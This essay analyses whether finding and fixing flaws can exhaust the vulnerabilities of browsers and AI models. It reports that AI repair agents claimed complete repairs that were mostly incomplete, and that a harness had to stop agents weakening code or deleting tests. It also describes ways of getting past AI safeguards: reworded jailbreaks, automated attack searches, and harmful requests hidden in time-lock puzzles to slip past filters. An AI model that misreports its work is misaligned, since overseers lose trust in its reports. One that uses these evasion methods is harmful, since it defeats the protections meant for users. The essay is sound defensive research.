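Whether more fixes are worth paying for depends on how many vulnerabilities there are. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, asked in 2014 whether they were sparse or dense, and Dan Geer took up the question in *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, a talk at that year's Black Hat conference. Geer was then chief information security officer at In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works for the CIA. Each repair removes a meaningful share of what attackers could use if vulnerabilities are sparse, but makes almost no difference if they are dense, and the money would then be better spent elsewhere. Geer proposed that the US government outbid every other buyer of vulnerabilities and then publish them all, which makes sense only if the supply can run out.

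One way to estimate how much each fix helps is to check how often two people independently find the same vulnerability. Suppose two teams each find 100 vulnerabilities. If 20 are on both lists, the second team found 20% of what the first team found, which suggests that it found about 20% of all the vulnerabilities and that the total is about 500. If only five are on both lists, the estimate is 2,000. The true total is probably larger in both cases, because both teams tend to find the easy bugs.

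Two studies from 2017 reached rather different estimates of how often people independently discover the same vulnerability. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in browsers, Android and the OpenSSL encryption library. It estimated that at least two people independently discover 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities within a year. For Android alone, the figure reached 20% within 90 days.

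Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied about 200 exploits, most of them for vulnerabilities that their holders had kept secret. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, they estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile of secret vulnerabilities in a year. An exploit and the vulnerability behind it lasted 6.9 years on average.

Differences between the two samples probably explain much of the gap. Herr and colleagues worked largely from public bug records, where many people hunt for the same easy bugs, while the RAND stockpile came from skilled specialists who had reason to prefer bugs that others would miss. The lower figure is more relevant to a maker worried about capable attackers. At 5.7% a year, outsiders would have found only about 44% of a stockpile after ten years. Similarly, most of the bugs that Anderson's Brian fixes are not the ones Paddy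 is using.

The best early evidence that a pool of vulnerabilities can shrink comes from the security-focused operating system OpenBSD. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter tracked 15 versions of it over seven and a half years. They separated vulnerabilities present at the start from those introduced by later code, which Ranum's monthly count of browser bugs could not do. The original vulnerabilities made up 62% of all those reported, and people reported them significantly less often over time.

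So fixing helped, but slowly. The median lifetime of the old vulnerabilities was at least 2.6 years, even though OpenBSD's developers audited it unusually well. The rate of reports could also have fallen because people were searching less, and Ozment and Schechter had no direct measure of search effort. Both the OpenBSD and the rediscovery figures describe the density of vulnerabilities that human searchers could find with the tools of the time.

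### Firefox and the promise of finding them all

AI models have since changed how much searching a software maker can do, and what kind. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, began using them on a large scale in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of them serious. Mozilla then tried an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and fixed 271 more in Firefox 150, released that April.

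Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concluded that "the defects are finite" and that defenders would soon be able to find all of them. (A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about.) Attackers had always had the advantage, it argued, because they could spend months of expert effort looking for one bug that automated tools had missed. But Mozilla had found no kind of vulnerability that human experts could discover and the model could not. The model had also found none that an elite human researcher could not have found, which suggested that stronger models would not uncover entirely new kinds.

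*Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) calls that number extraordinary. The finding also bears on the 2014 question of whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Firefox received 423 security fixes in April, more than in all of 2025. Counts in earlier years were low because people could search only so hard, and many vulnerabilities remained to be found. Vulnerabilities in one of the world's most carefully tested programs had therefore been dense for human searchers.

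The k/t law also describes a finite pool of defects, so knowing that the defects are finite does not settle the matter. Mozilla needs to search until it has found even the rarest bug that matters, as in the 60-bug program after a billion tests. Discoveries should then drop sharply and stay low, even when someone new starts looking. In May, Mozilla wrote that they "haven't bottomed on all the latent bugs".

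Firefox's counts from the autumn of 2026 show no such drop. The release at the end of September fixed 76 vulnerabilities (Antipov, *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими*, 2026). Firefox 158 followed on 13 October with 77 fixes, according to the Japanese software news site 窓の杜 (*「Firefox 158」が正式公開*, 2026). Firefox 159, two weeks later, had 167 (Security NEXT, *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開*, 2026). The two November releases had 99 and 110 (窓の杜, *Mozilla、「Firefox 160」を正式リリース*, 2026; 窓の杜, *Mozilla、「Firefox 161」を正式リリース*, 2026).

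Comparing these figures with the 271 in Firefox 150 would be misleading. Firefox now has a new release every two weeks, as OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 161* (2026) notes, so each one has less time to collect fixes. Monthly totals are a better guide:

| Period | Firefox security fixes per month |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 20–30 |
| February and March 2026 | 60–70 |
| April 2026 | 423 |
| October 2026 (versions 158 and 159) | 244 |
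| November 2026 (versions 160 and 161) | 209 |

Mozilla also stopped grouping many internally discovered bugs under one entry in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026) announced that each bug would now get its own entry. This makes the autumn totals look larger than the old CVE counts, but they should be roughly comparable with the figure of 423, which already counted bugs individually. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) warned in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, partly because companies do not have to list bugs they find themselves.

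With those reservations, the autumn rate was about half the April peak but still at least seven times the monthly rate of 2025. The bugs were not obviously becoming less serious, since Mozilla rated 66% of the 271 bugs in April and 65% of the 167 in Firefox 159 as high severity.

As a rough comparison, the k/t law predicts that if Mozilla had searched equally hard and in the same way every month from February, it would have found about 29% as many bugs in October as in April, or 123, and about 110 in November. The actual totals were nearly twice as high. Mozilla may have searched harder, used better models or added new code with new bugs, and the published counts do not separate these causes. The counts therefore cannot refute the claim that the old bugs are running out, but they do not support it yet.

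Discoveries by outsiders are better evidence of how many vulnerabilities remain. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (November 2026). By then Mozilla had been searching with AI for about nine months. Some of the 81 may have been in recent code, but if Mozilla had already found nearly all the vulnerabilities, another searcher should not have found that many.

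A smaller project had a similar experience. radare2 is a free toolkit for analysing programs, with more than a million lines of code and one main maintainer, who works on it as a hobby and writes as pancake. According to *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), pancake had fixed every bug that OpenAI's Daybreak tool found early in the year. In the autumn, pancake received 372 more reports from Anthropic's scanner and found no false alarms among them. Brady and colleagues had seen the same thing when a new tester examined an already tested program, but here both testers were AI systems.

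Other widely used programs still had serious holes. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) reported in October that an unreleased model had found critical vulnerabilities in major browsers and operating systems.

The fixes are still useful. An attacker with access to the same models would find many of the same bugs, but could not use the ones Mozilla had already fixed against an updated browser. A fix therefore becomes more valuable as searching gets cheaper and different searchers converge on the same bugs. The companies could measure this convergence by comparing their lists. If a new AI search found mostly vulnerabilities that Mozilla already knew about, that would be much better evidence of a shrinking pool of undiscovered bugs than any monthly total.

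### Why a language model may be harder to drain

Mozilla's hope could still turn out to be right for Firefox, but the reasons it might be right apply much less well to an AI model.

Browsers accept a practically unlimited number of web pages, just as chatbots accept endless messages, so unlimited input alone doesn't explain the difference. The failures that web pages trigger come from mistakes in a finite body of code, and one repair can stop every page that relies on the same mistake. The k/t law is a count of these mistakes, and each fix removes one for good unless someone reintroduces it.

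Nobody has a comparable list for a language model, which has no faulty lines of code to rewrite. Training a model to refuse one request usually makes a harmful answer less likely but still possible. Ordinary rewording can make a harmful answer far more likely, as it did with Phi-4, so training the model to refuse the original wording may remove very little of the total risk. Some failures share a cause, but the developer has to infer it from the model's behaviour and can't check a file to confirm that it is gone.

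It is also harder to tell when a search has found a failure in a chatbot than in a browser. Mozilla's system runs the browser on a test case, and standard tools detect the memory errors that many serious bugs cause. This lets the system discard false alarms and developers rerun the same tests after every change. Whether a chatbot's answer is harmful often depends on judgement and context, and a single rerun is weak evidence because the answers vary from run to run.

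The results of the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed fit this picture but do not prove it. Successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to attempts. If attackers had been working through a fixed list of causes, the number of new causes they found should have grown more and more slowly. But the organisers counted successful attacks, many of which shared a cause, and nobody was patching the models during the contest. Researchers would have to repeat the test, grouping attacks by cause and fixing the models along the way.

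Code could also lose its advantage. Mozilla's optimism depends on Firefox being built in separate parts so that people can reason about it. Mozilla warned in a footnote that as AI writes more software, programs may grow beyond what people can understand, and their bugs may become more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. Developers would then be adding new bugs while trying to remove the existing ones.

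## Does fixing one failure also stop its variants?

One repair can stop every input that relies on the same mistake, but only if the programmer corrects the mistake itself. Many patches block only the reported input, or the route the reporter took, and leave other routes to the mistake open.

*P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in the Java library plexus-utils that received a patch of each kind. The library unpacks archives, which are files that contain other files, each with a name that specifies where to put it. An attacker could choose a name that made the library write a file outside the folder the user had picked. In 2016 the developers added a check that the file's full path began with the folder's path, which stopped the reported attack and many like it. But if the user picked a folder called "reports", a file bound for a neighbouring folder called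 "reports-old" also passed, because its path began with the same letters. More than nine years later, the developers made the check include the slash after the folder's name, so that only files inside "reports" passed.

The 2016 developers understood the flaw and put the check in the right place, but they drew the boundary slightly wrong. Rerunning the reported attack could not reveal the error, because their patch stopped that attack.

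Maddie Stone, who worked at Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for zero-days, wrote in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021) that a complete patch must be both correct and comprehensive. A patch is correct if nobody can still exploit the vulnerability, and comprehensive if developers have applied the fix everywhere it is needed, including to variants.

### How many attacks reuse an old flaw

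Project Zero also recorded 24 zero-days found in real attacks in 2020. Stone judged six of them to be closely related to flaws that were already public. In some cases, the attackers had only needed to change a line or two of code.

The longest series involved Internet Explorer. Its old scripting engine sometimes lost track of a variable while clearing memory, and between December 2018 and January 2020 one group of attackers exploited four versions of this mistake, using the same technique each time. Microsoft's patch for the second version did not even block the attack it was meant to stop. MIT Technology Review's *Google says it’s too easy for hackers to find new security flaws* counted at least five exploited flaws in the series. Stone counted four, because Microsoft had withdrawn its statement that attackers were using the fifth.

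Stone (2022) found a higher share of variants in the first half of 2022, and Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) gave figures for the full year:

| Period | Zero-days detected in attacks | Variants of earlier flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| January to mid-June 2022 | 18 | at least 9 | at least 50% |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 | 41% |

Eight of the 17 variants in 2022 were related to flaws that attackers had already used in 2020 or 2021. The Hacker News (2022) similarly quoted Stone as saying that attackers in 2021 were succeeding with "the same bug patterns and exploitation techniques".

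The rise from 25% to 41% does not prove that patches got worse. Google listed four possible causes and thought all of them probably contributed: defenders had become better at recognising variants, they had become better at detecting attacks that used them, attackers were using more variants, and makers were fixing flaws less thoroughly.

The counts also mix different problems. At least two of the 2022 variants were old flaws that makers had fixed and later reintroduced, so the makers had failed to keep a fix in place. One of the 2020 variants was in Apple's Safari browser and resembled a flaw reported in Microsoft's code six years earlier. Both companies had copied the code from Adobe more than 20 years before, and Stone was unsure whether anyone could have expected Apple to notice.

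These figures give the share of attacks that reuse old flaws, not the share of patches that leave variants behind. Software makers issue thousands of security patches a year, and only 17 variants turned up in attacks in 2022, so for most patches, no one saw attackers use a variant. But defenders miss many attacks, and attackers never try to get around most patches.

Iranmanesh and colleagues collected 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs, wrote attacks by hand, and ran them before and after each program's official fix. In 40 cases, at least one attack still worked after the fix. Developers later closed 14 of these gaps, one of them nine and a half years after the original fix. The researchers did not choose the cases at random, and they decided which attacks counted as the same vulnerability, so 40% is not an estimate for all software. The result does suggest that official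 fixes are often too narrow, even where no attack has exposed the gap.

### Why makers ship narrow fixes

Stone told MIT Technology Review that most security teams have little time and few resources. If their incentives are also wrong, they check only that they have fixed the specific flaw they are working on. John Simpson, a researcher at the security firm Trend Micro, described a maker that fixed one line of code and left the same type of flaw on the next line.

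An anonymous reader's comment under Schneier's *On Vulnerability-Adjacent Vulnerabilities* (2021) gives one explanation for narrow fixes. Managers at some companies, the reader wrote, rate programmers by how many problem reports they close and give no credit for finding similar flaws. A programmer who leaves those flaws alone will also have easy reports to close later. This is a single comment, but it shows how a company can reward narrow fixes without intending to.

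Makers also have good reason to release a patch quickly, because searching for a flaw's variants first leaves users exposed for longer. Stone acknowledged this tension. A maker could ship a narrow patch at once and a broader one later, but only if someone keeps working on the problem after the first patch makes it look solved. In June 2020, Microsoft patched a Windows printing flaw, but the patch only changed how an attacker would trigger it. Project Zero reported this in September, and Microsoft released the fuller fix the following January.

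Developers often use the reported attack to work out a patch and then test the patch with that same attack, which can hide the fact that variants still work. Iranmanesh and colleagues measured how misleading this can be for LoopRepair, an automated repair tool that checks its patches against a single crashing input. LoopRepair reported a successful patch for 30 of 40 vulnerabilities. The researchers then ran their own attacks, all of which the official fixes stop. LoopRepair's patches stopped every attack for only 10 of the 39 vulnerabilities the researchers could measure.

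Stone recommended finding the underlying cause, searching for the same mistake elsewhere, and letting the person who reported the flaw examine the patch before release. Reporters often know enough to break a weak patch, but many never look at what the maker did about the bug.

### Attacking the patch

AI agents now make it easy to attack a patch as soon as someone has written it. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), Heldt, Turk and colleagues had agents attack and repair five pieces of software whose flaws had no published solution. Some of the flaws were real ones the researchers had reported privately and the makers had not yet patched.

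One analysis covered periods in which the software stayed the same, the original exploit failed, and the researchers had tested at least one other exploit. There were 524 such periods during the defenders' work, and another exploit succeeded in 92 of them, or about 18%. In some of these periods, the defender was halfway through a repair, so the figure includes unfinished patches. Many periods also came from the same session, so the effective sample size is much smaller than 524.

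Another analysis covered repeated contests between an attacker and a defender that both used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which it responded after the defender changed the source code.

The defender could also lose a round because the changed program would not build or no longer worked properly, so the 98% figure is not the share of patches that attackers got around. The researchers reviewed only five rounds in enough detail to tell what had happened to the patch. In one of them, a test confirmed that the patch had stopped the original exploit. The attacker then read the patch, and a later test showed a successful attack.

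The repairs were also difficult in themselves. In separate tests with seven AI systems, the average repair score was zero in two of the five environments, so some of the 115 losses probably came from bad repairs rather than clever attacks. The rounds were not independent, because the agents kept their sessions and the altered software from one round to the next. Both of the defender's wins came in the same environment.

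Whether attackers can examine the patch also matters. Assuming they can is realistic for most released software, because anyone can compare the old and new versions. It is less realistic for a chatbot, whose users normally cannot read the maker's filters or training data, although they can learn about them by trial and error.

The defenders often overestimated their own repairs. In a sample of repair records from the five environments, the agent claimed a complete repair in 12 cases with a known score, and 9 of those repairs were incomplete. Hints about where the flaw was raised repair scores in three environments and made no difference in the other two. More structured instructions for self-review changed the result in only one of nine comparisons.

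The agents did much better when the test was easier. The researchers also gave three AI systems 209 published memory flaws, and counted a repair as successful if the program still built and the known exploit no longer had a visible effect. The systems repaired between 57% and 85% of them. The gap with the contests is probably due in part to nobody attacking these repairs again, but this test also used different programs and mostly older models.

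P2Patch, the system built by Iranmanesh and colleagues, uses such attacks to improve a patch before accepting it. One AI agent writes a working exploit, and a second agent changes the program until the exploit fails. The first agent then attacks the changed program, looking for a different exploit of the same vulnerability. Each successful exploit becomes another test that the final patch must pass. This cycle lasts up to four rounds. A separate program runs the tests so that neither agent judges its own success. It also prevents the first agent from weakening the code and the second from deleting the tests.

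In 41 of 101 runs, the attacking agent found another exploit after the patch blocked the first one, for a total of 68. In the other runs that reached this stage, it found nothing within its budget, so most first patches held up against this attacker. Its success rate did not fall in later rounds, but only the programs with the weakest patches got that far. The researchers did not automatically check whether each new exploit used a different route, so the 41% may include runs in which the agent only reworded an earlier exploit.

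To judge the final patches, the researchers used attacks that neither agent had seen:

| Attacks never shown to the agents | Blocked after a single repair | Blocked by P2Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Those the official fix stops (101 vulnerabilities) | 78.1% | 84.7% |
| Those the official fix misses (40 vulnerabilities) | 42.1% | 62.5% |

The average cost rose from $0.45 to $2.09 per vulnerability, which is far less than a second emergency patch would cost. A few programs accounted for most of the gains. On the attacks that the official fixes stop, P2Patch did better for 17 vulnerabilities, worse for three and the same for 81. All three losses arose before the attack rounds began, and those rounds never lowered a score.

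These tests used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. With GLM 5.2, a stronger model, P2Patch blocked 92.1% and 79.5% of the attacks in the two sets. The attacking agent also got around the early patches more often, in 47% of runs, and in 12 runs it used all four rounds. The stronger attacker therefore led to better patches, but this depends on the attacker working for the system's maker.

### A ban on one word

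A developer who trains an AI model to avoid one failure has to hope that the training also prevents others. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) studied this in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, using a deliberately simple rule that the model must never write the word "purple". Most safety rules are unclear in borderline cases, so a model may break one because it was poorly defined. This rule was perfectly defined, so any failure had to come from how the developers enforced it.

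The researchers trained three small open models on 2,841 questions likely to elicit the forbidden word. On 285 new questions, all three models avoided it every time, so the training carried over to ordinary variants. The researchers then ran an automated search for inputs that would make the models use the word again. On those inputs, the trained models avoided it at most 3.5% of the time.

Next they patched the models by training them on ten of the successful attacks. The patched models withstood 100% of attempts using ten new attacks that the same search had found before the patch. But when the researchers repeated the search against the patched models, the defence's success rate fell to between 0% and 8.7%. One of the three models resisted this second search until the researchers changed the form of the attack.

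The patch therefore blocked existing variants but not the new ones an attacker could find by searching for ways around it. A developer who tests a fix on known jailbreaks could see a perfect score and still have a model that is easy to break.

Each fix did make the next attack harder. For one of the models, the search took 100 steps before any training, more than 500 after the first round and 2,300 after the second, which is still easy for a computer. The conference version, *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking with the Purple Problem*, also reported that all the existing training and input defences it tested failed once attackers adapted and used more computing power.

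A simple filter that rejected any answer containing "purple" worked because it could apply the definition exactly. "Dangerous advice" has no exact definition, so no filter can do the same for it. A filter for harmful answers will have every gap in its maker's idea of harm, much as the first plexus-utils check was based on a faulty idea of what it meant to be inside a folder.

The study is now mainly of historical interest. The models had about 7 billion parameters, and the attacker had full access to their weights, which users of most commercial chatbots don't have. Current models are much harder to break, as the prompt injection contest suggests, but that contest did not measure how well a fix works against attacks designed to get around it.

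A 2026 case suggests that the problem persists. In May, the British security company Mindgard told OpenAI that a prompt could make ChatGPT produce violent and sexually explicit images. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S\*\* Crime Scene' Images*, the researchers believed that OpenAI later tried to block the prompt, but minor changes got past the block. OpenAI added further measures after receiving enquiries about the case. TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026), relaying a BBC report from June, reported OpenAI's statement that it had put new safeguards in place. The researchers maintained that small changes to the prompt could still defeat the safeguards, and IBTimes UK reported that they had supplied a newly generated image as evidence.

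In July, Mindgard said that the same jailbreak worked on Grok, a chatbot from SpaceXAI. When reporters tried the prompt, Grok repeatedly refused, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). Mindgard replied that repeated attempts could eventually succeed.

A handful of images shows that users could still reach the blocked content, but not how much harder OpenAI's changes had made it. If a prompt used to work on every attempt and a changed version works once in 50, the patch is useful because it would discourage a curious user, even though a determined one would keep trying.

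### The nearest unblocked strategy

In the Arbital article *Nearest unblocked strategy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a general reason to expect variants after a fix. His argument was originally about an AI system that searches for the best way to achieve a goal. If the system ranks option X highest and its designers add a penalty for X, the system will move to the next best option, which is often the one most similar to X that the penalty does not cover.

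If designers told a powerful AI to make people happy and then forbade it to give them heroin, it would probably find another drug or trick with much the same effect. As *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out, the banned behaviour probably scored highly. Similar behaviours are therefore likely to score highly too.

*Nearest unblocked strategy* gives three conditions under which the problem should keep coming back. Something must be searching for ways to reach a goal. The options must be too numerous and complicated for the designers to list every one that resembles the banned option. And the designers must be unable to state exactly what they want. A ban on playing in the centre works in noughts and crosses because the board has only nine squares, and anyone can check that no other square serves almost the same purpose. Chess has far too many positions to list, but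 its rules define winning exactly, so designers do not need to keep patching a chess program's definition of a win.

The essay notes that when a law bans a profitable practice, people adopt a similar one that barely complies. Attackers can switch methods in the same way because they care about the result, not the route. Attacks on chatbots meet all three conditions, while attacks on a browser meet them less fully because the routes all depend on mistakes in a finite body of code.

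We can use the argument to predict what a searcher will try next, but not how well it will work. Let v₁ and v₂ be the attacker's profits from the best and second-best routes, after subtracting the costs of finding and using them. Closing the best route lowers the attacker's profit by v₁ − v₂ if the attacker switches to the second. Suppose a successful attack is worth $10,000 and the best route costs $1,000. If a patch leaves open a variant that costs $1,100, the profit falls from $9,000 to $8,900 and the attacker will hardly notice. If the patch removes the cause and the next independent flaw costs $12,000 to find, the attacker would lose $2,000 by continuing, so one who wants money will give up or choose another target.

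Project Zero aimed to create this second situation. In its reviews, it called for fixes that force attackers to "start from scratch" by finding a new vulnerability, studying a new part of the system and developing a new method of exploiting it. A patch can therefore be worth making even if another route always exists.

Browsers provide some evidence that fixes can also stop variants. The number of browser zero-days detected in attacks fell from 26 in 2021 to 15 in 2022, after browser makers had added defences that made whole groups of flaws harder to exploit. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) report that browsers accounted for less than 10% of the 90 zero-days Google tracked in 2025. They took this as a sign that the defences were working, but added that attackers had also become better at hiding. The decline is weaker evidence for fixing flaws one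 at a time, because it was mostly due to the broad defences.

Many attackers seem to have switched to other companies' products. The total of 90 zero-days was well within the range of the previous four years, and a record 48% of them were in business software and equipment, including network security devices. A browser maker can therefore drive attackers away while its users remain exposed through other products.

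On phones, stronger defences forced some attackers to combine vulnerabilities. Several attacks discovered in 2025 used three or more in sequence. Patching any one would have broken the whole attack until the attackers found a replacement.

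## Could finding and fixing ever reach the last failure?

Find-and-fix can close every hole in a system if the number of holes is finite and the maker meets three conditions. Majumdar and Chavan (2026) proved this for a simple model of testing and repair in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*.

The model runs in rounds. At the start of each round, some attacks are open, meaning they work against the system. During the round, the maker learns of some open attacks from testers or real incidents, then updates the defences. The discovery condition is that every open attack has at least a minimum chance, ε, of being discovered in each round, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The repair condition is that the maker fixes everything it discovers before the next round starts. The retention condition is that no later update reopens an attack.

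If there are N attacks, the chance that at least one is still open after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)^t. This bound shrinks towards zero as t grows, so with probability 1 the maker eventually fixes them all.

In each round, the testers have at least an ε chance of finding any given open attack, and the maker fixes what they find, so the attack has at most a 1 − ε chance of staying open. Fixed attacks stay fixed, so the chance that an attack is still open after t rounds is at most (1 − ε)^t. The chance that at least one of N attacks is still open is at most the sum of their separate chances, which gives the bound N(1 − ε)^t. The bound holds even if the testers change their methods as they go, because ε is a minimum that applies whatever they have done before. Majumdar and Chavan also checked the proof with the proof checker Lean.

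Suppose there are 1,000 attacks, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of being discovered per round. The maker can then be 99% sure of having found them all after about 11,500 rounds. With a million attacks and the same chance of discovery, it would need about 18,400 rounds, but halving the chance of discovery doubles the number of rounds. The number of attacks therefore matters mainly because spreading the same amount of testing over more attacks lowers the chance of discovering each one.

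For systems whose answers vary, such as chatbots, an attack can count as closed in the model once its chance of success is below a threshold that the maker chooses. A closed attack will still sometimes succeed if it is tried enough times, so the fixing could be finished without failures stopping.

### One attack at a time or one family at a time

Majumdar and Chavan compare two makers whose testers pick one attack at random in each round. One maker's repairs close only the attack that the testers picked. When k of 1,000 attacks are still open, the chance of picking an open one is k/1,000, so the average wait for the next repair is 1,000/k rounds. Closing all 1,000 attacks therefore takes an average of 1,000 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000), or about 7,485 rounds. On average, the first 500 repairs take about 693 of those rounds, while the last ten take about 2,929, including 1,000 for the final repair.

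The other maker faces the same 1,000 attacks, but they fall into ten families of 100, and each repair closes a whole family. The total is then 10 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10), or about 29 rounds. This maker needs only ten repairs, and it finds the last family in about ten rounds because any of its 100 members will reveal it.

The advantage remains even when some patches fail. If a patch closes the family only half the time and otherwise changes nothing, the average doubles to about 59 rounds. Rare families add more rounds. If one family has a single member and the other nine share the remaining 999 attacks, the maker needs about 1,000 rounds, nearly all of them spent waiting for that one attack. Given how often patches miss variants, most makers probably need between 29 and 7,485 rounds.

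The maker can still be sure of eventually finding an attack if its chance of discovery declines over time, as long as the decline isn't too fast. If the chance is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the maker will eventually find the attack. If it is 1/4, then 1/9, 1/16 and so on, there is a 50% chance that the maker never will. A company that keeps a testing method but uses it less and less may therefore never find some attacks.

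### When the attack surface keeps growing

Texts up to a fixed length form a finite set, so the theorem can apply to them. If the length limit keeps rising, only a weaker result holds. The maker still closes each attack eventually, but all of them may never be closed at the same time.

For example, suppose one new attack becomes possible in each round and every open attack has a 10% chance of discovery per round. An average attack stays open for ten rounds, so about ten are open at any time, and an attacker needs only one of them. After 1,000 rounds the maker has closed about 990 attacks but is no closer to finishing.

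The number of inputs an attacker can try grows very quickly as models accept longer inputs. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 words and word fragments, each extra one that fits in the input multiplies the number of possible texts by 100,000. Most of those texts are harmless or meaningless, but Majumdar and Chavan point to published attacks that work only in long inputs or long conversations, which tests on short prompts cannot rule out.

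New tools and sources of information have a similar effect, because a request that was safe on its own may not be safe once the model can read files or send messages. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025) measured the effect of adding documents like those a chatbot retrieves when it looks something up. The added documents changed the verdicts of filters that check users' requests in 10.9% of cases, and of filters that check answers in 8.4%. Most of the changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

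A new model version can replace many of the old failures with new ones. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) ran automated attacks on four generations of Google's Gemma models. Attacks found on one generation worked on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time, but new searches succeeded 19.0% of the time on Gemma 2, 33.7% on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4. Each generation had mostly its own failures, so a list of attacks fixed in one would have been a poor guide to the next. The researchers ran only three searches per model, too few to be sure how the generations rank.

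### Vassilev's argument from Gödel

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every attack. The paper adapts a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement.

The proof uses a hypothetical checker, a program that verifies proofs of claims about prompts. For any number n, one such claim is that every program that prints a certain prompt is longer than n bits. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. But there are infinitely many prohibited prompts, since anyone can write a longer version of an existing one, so the claim must be true of infinitely many of them.

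Suppose the checker could verify the claim for some prompt. A short program could then go through all prompts and proofs until the checker accepted one, and print that prompt. Apart from a fixed amount of code, this program only needs to contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. For large n, the program is much shorter than n bits, yet it prints a prompt that no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker cannot verify the claim for any prompt, even though the claim is true of infinitely many.

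The argument assumes that the guardrails are a fixed set of rules that a computer can run, and that prompts can be any length. A second version covers prompts of limited length.

The conclusion about guardrails does not follow from this proof. The checker cannot prove how short a program could print the prompt, but a guardrail can block the prompt without knowing that. The proof doesn't even rule out a guardrail that blocks every prompt, which would be useless but would stop all attacks. NIST announced in June 2026 that the proof means there will always be a way to make an AI system disregard its rules. That may well be true, but Vassilev also gives better, practical reasons to believe it: human language is ambiguous, and modern models accept far more text than anyone could test. The proof doesn't give attackers a method for finding a prompt that works, or show how long the search would take.

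Even if Vassilev's conclusion is right, it is compatible with the theorem about finite surfaces. Every fixed defence can miss some attack without any single attack getting past every defence. Majumdar and Chavan illustrate this by numbering the attacks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and letting the defence in round t stop the first t attacks. Every version of the defence misses infinitely many attacks, yet attack number 50 stops working in round 50 and never works again. A maker can likewise block every attack in a finite test set while attacks outside it still work.

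All the prompts up to a given length form a finite set, which is why Vassilev's second version might seem to clash with the theorem. But in principle a maker could list the right verdict for each prompt, and a filter that looked up the answer would never be wrong. A perfect filter is therefore logically possible on a finite set, although nobody could write such a list in practice. Vassilev also recommends updating the guardrails whenever someone finds a new attack, to try to make the next one cost more than attackers can afford.

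### Filters weaker than the model they guard

A filter that reads every prompt before the model does usually has to be smaller and faster than the model, or it would cost too much to run. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this difference in computing power can make a filter useless.

Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which seal a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computing. In the standard kind, the solver has to square a number over and over. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra machines don't speed up the work. The puzzle's maker knows a shortcut that seals the message quickly. In the proof, a harmful request is sealed in a puzzle, which is hidden in an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has enough time to open the puzzle, but a much faster filter does not, and cannot tell that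 the prompt contains one.

The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model, has no access to the model's internal workings while in use, and lets innocent prompts through. Without that last condition, the filter could block everything.

Under these assumptions, there is some model that no such filter can protect, but the theorem does not show that every model is like this. The researchers designed theirs to look for hidden puzzles and follow the instructions inside, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. The proof therefore does not estimate how often a filter on a real chatbot will fail. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* draws the broader conclusion in its title. It also reports some practical support from another team,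 which was inspired by the proof and exploited the same difference in computing power to get forbidden answers from Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

The theorem would not apply to a filter as powerful as the model, but such a filter would be expensive, and the maker would have to make sure the filter itself was safe. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) instead proposes detecting harm from a model's internal states, which external filters cannot access.

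Ball and colleagues also proved that a filter that checks answers can fail even when it has more computing time than the model, but the proof applies only when harm is hard to recognise. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that in this result the harm depends on the answer alone, while the filter sees both the prompt and the answer, so it fails despite the extra information. When harm is easy to recognise, checking answers is simple, as it was for the filter that rejected the word "purple". The result matters more for something like a business plan whose harm becomes clear only when someone carries it out.

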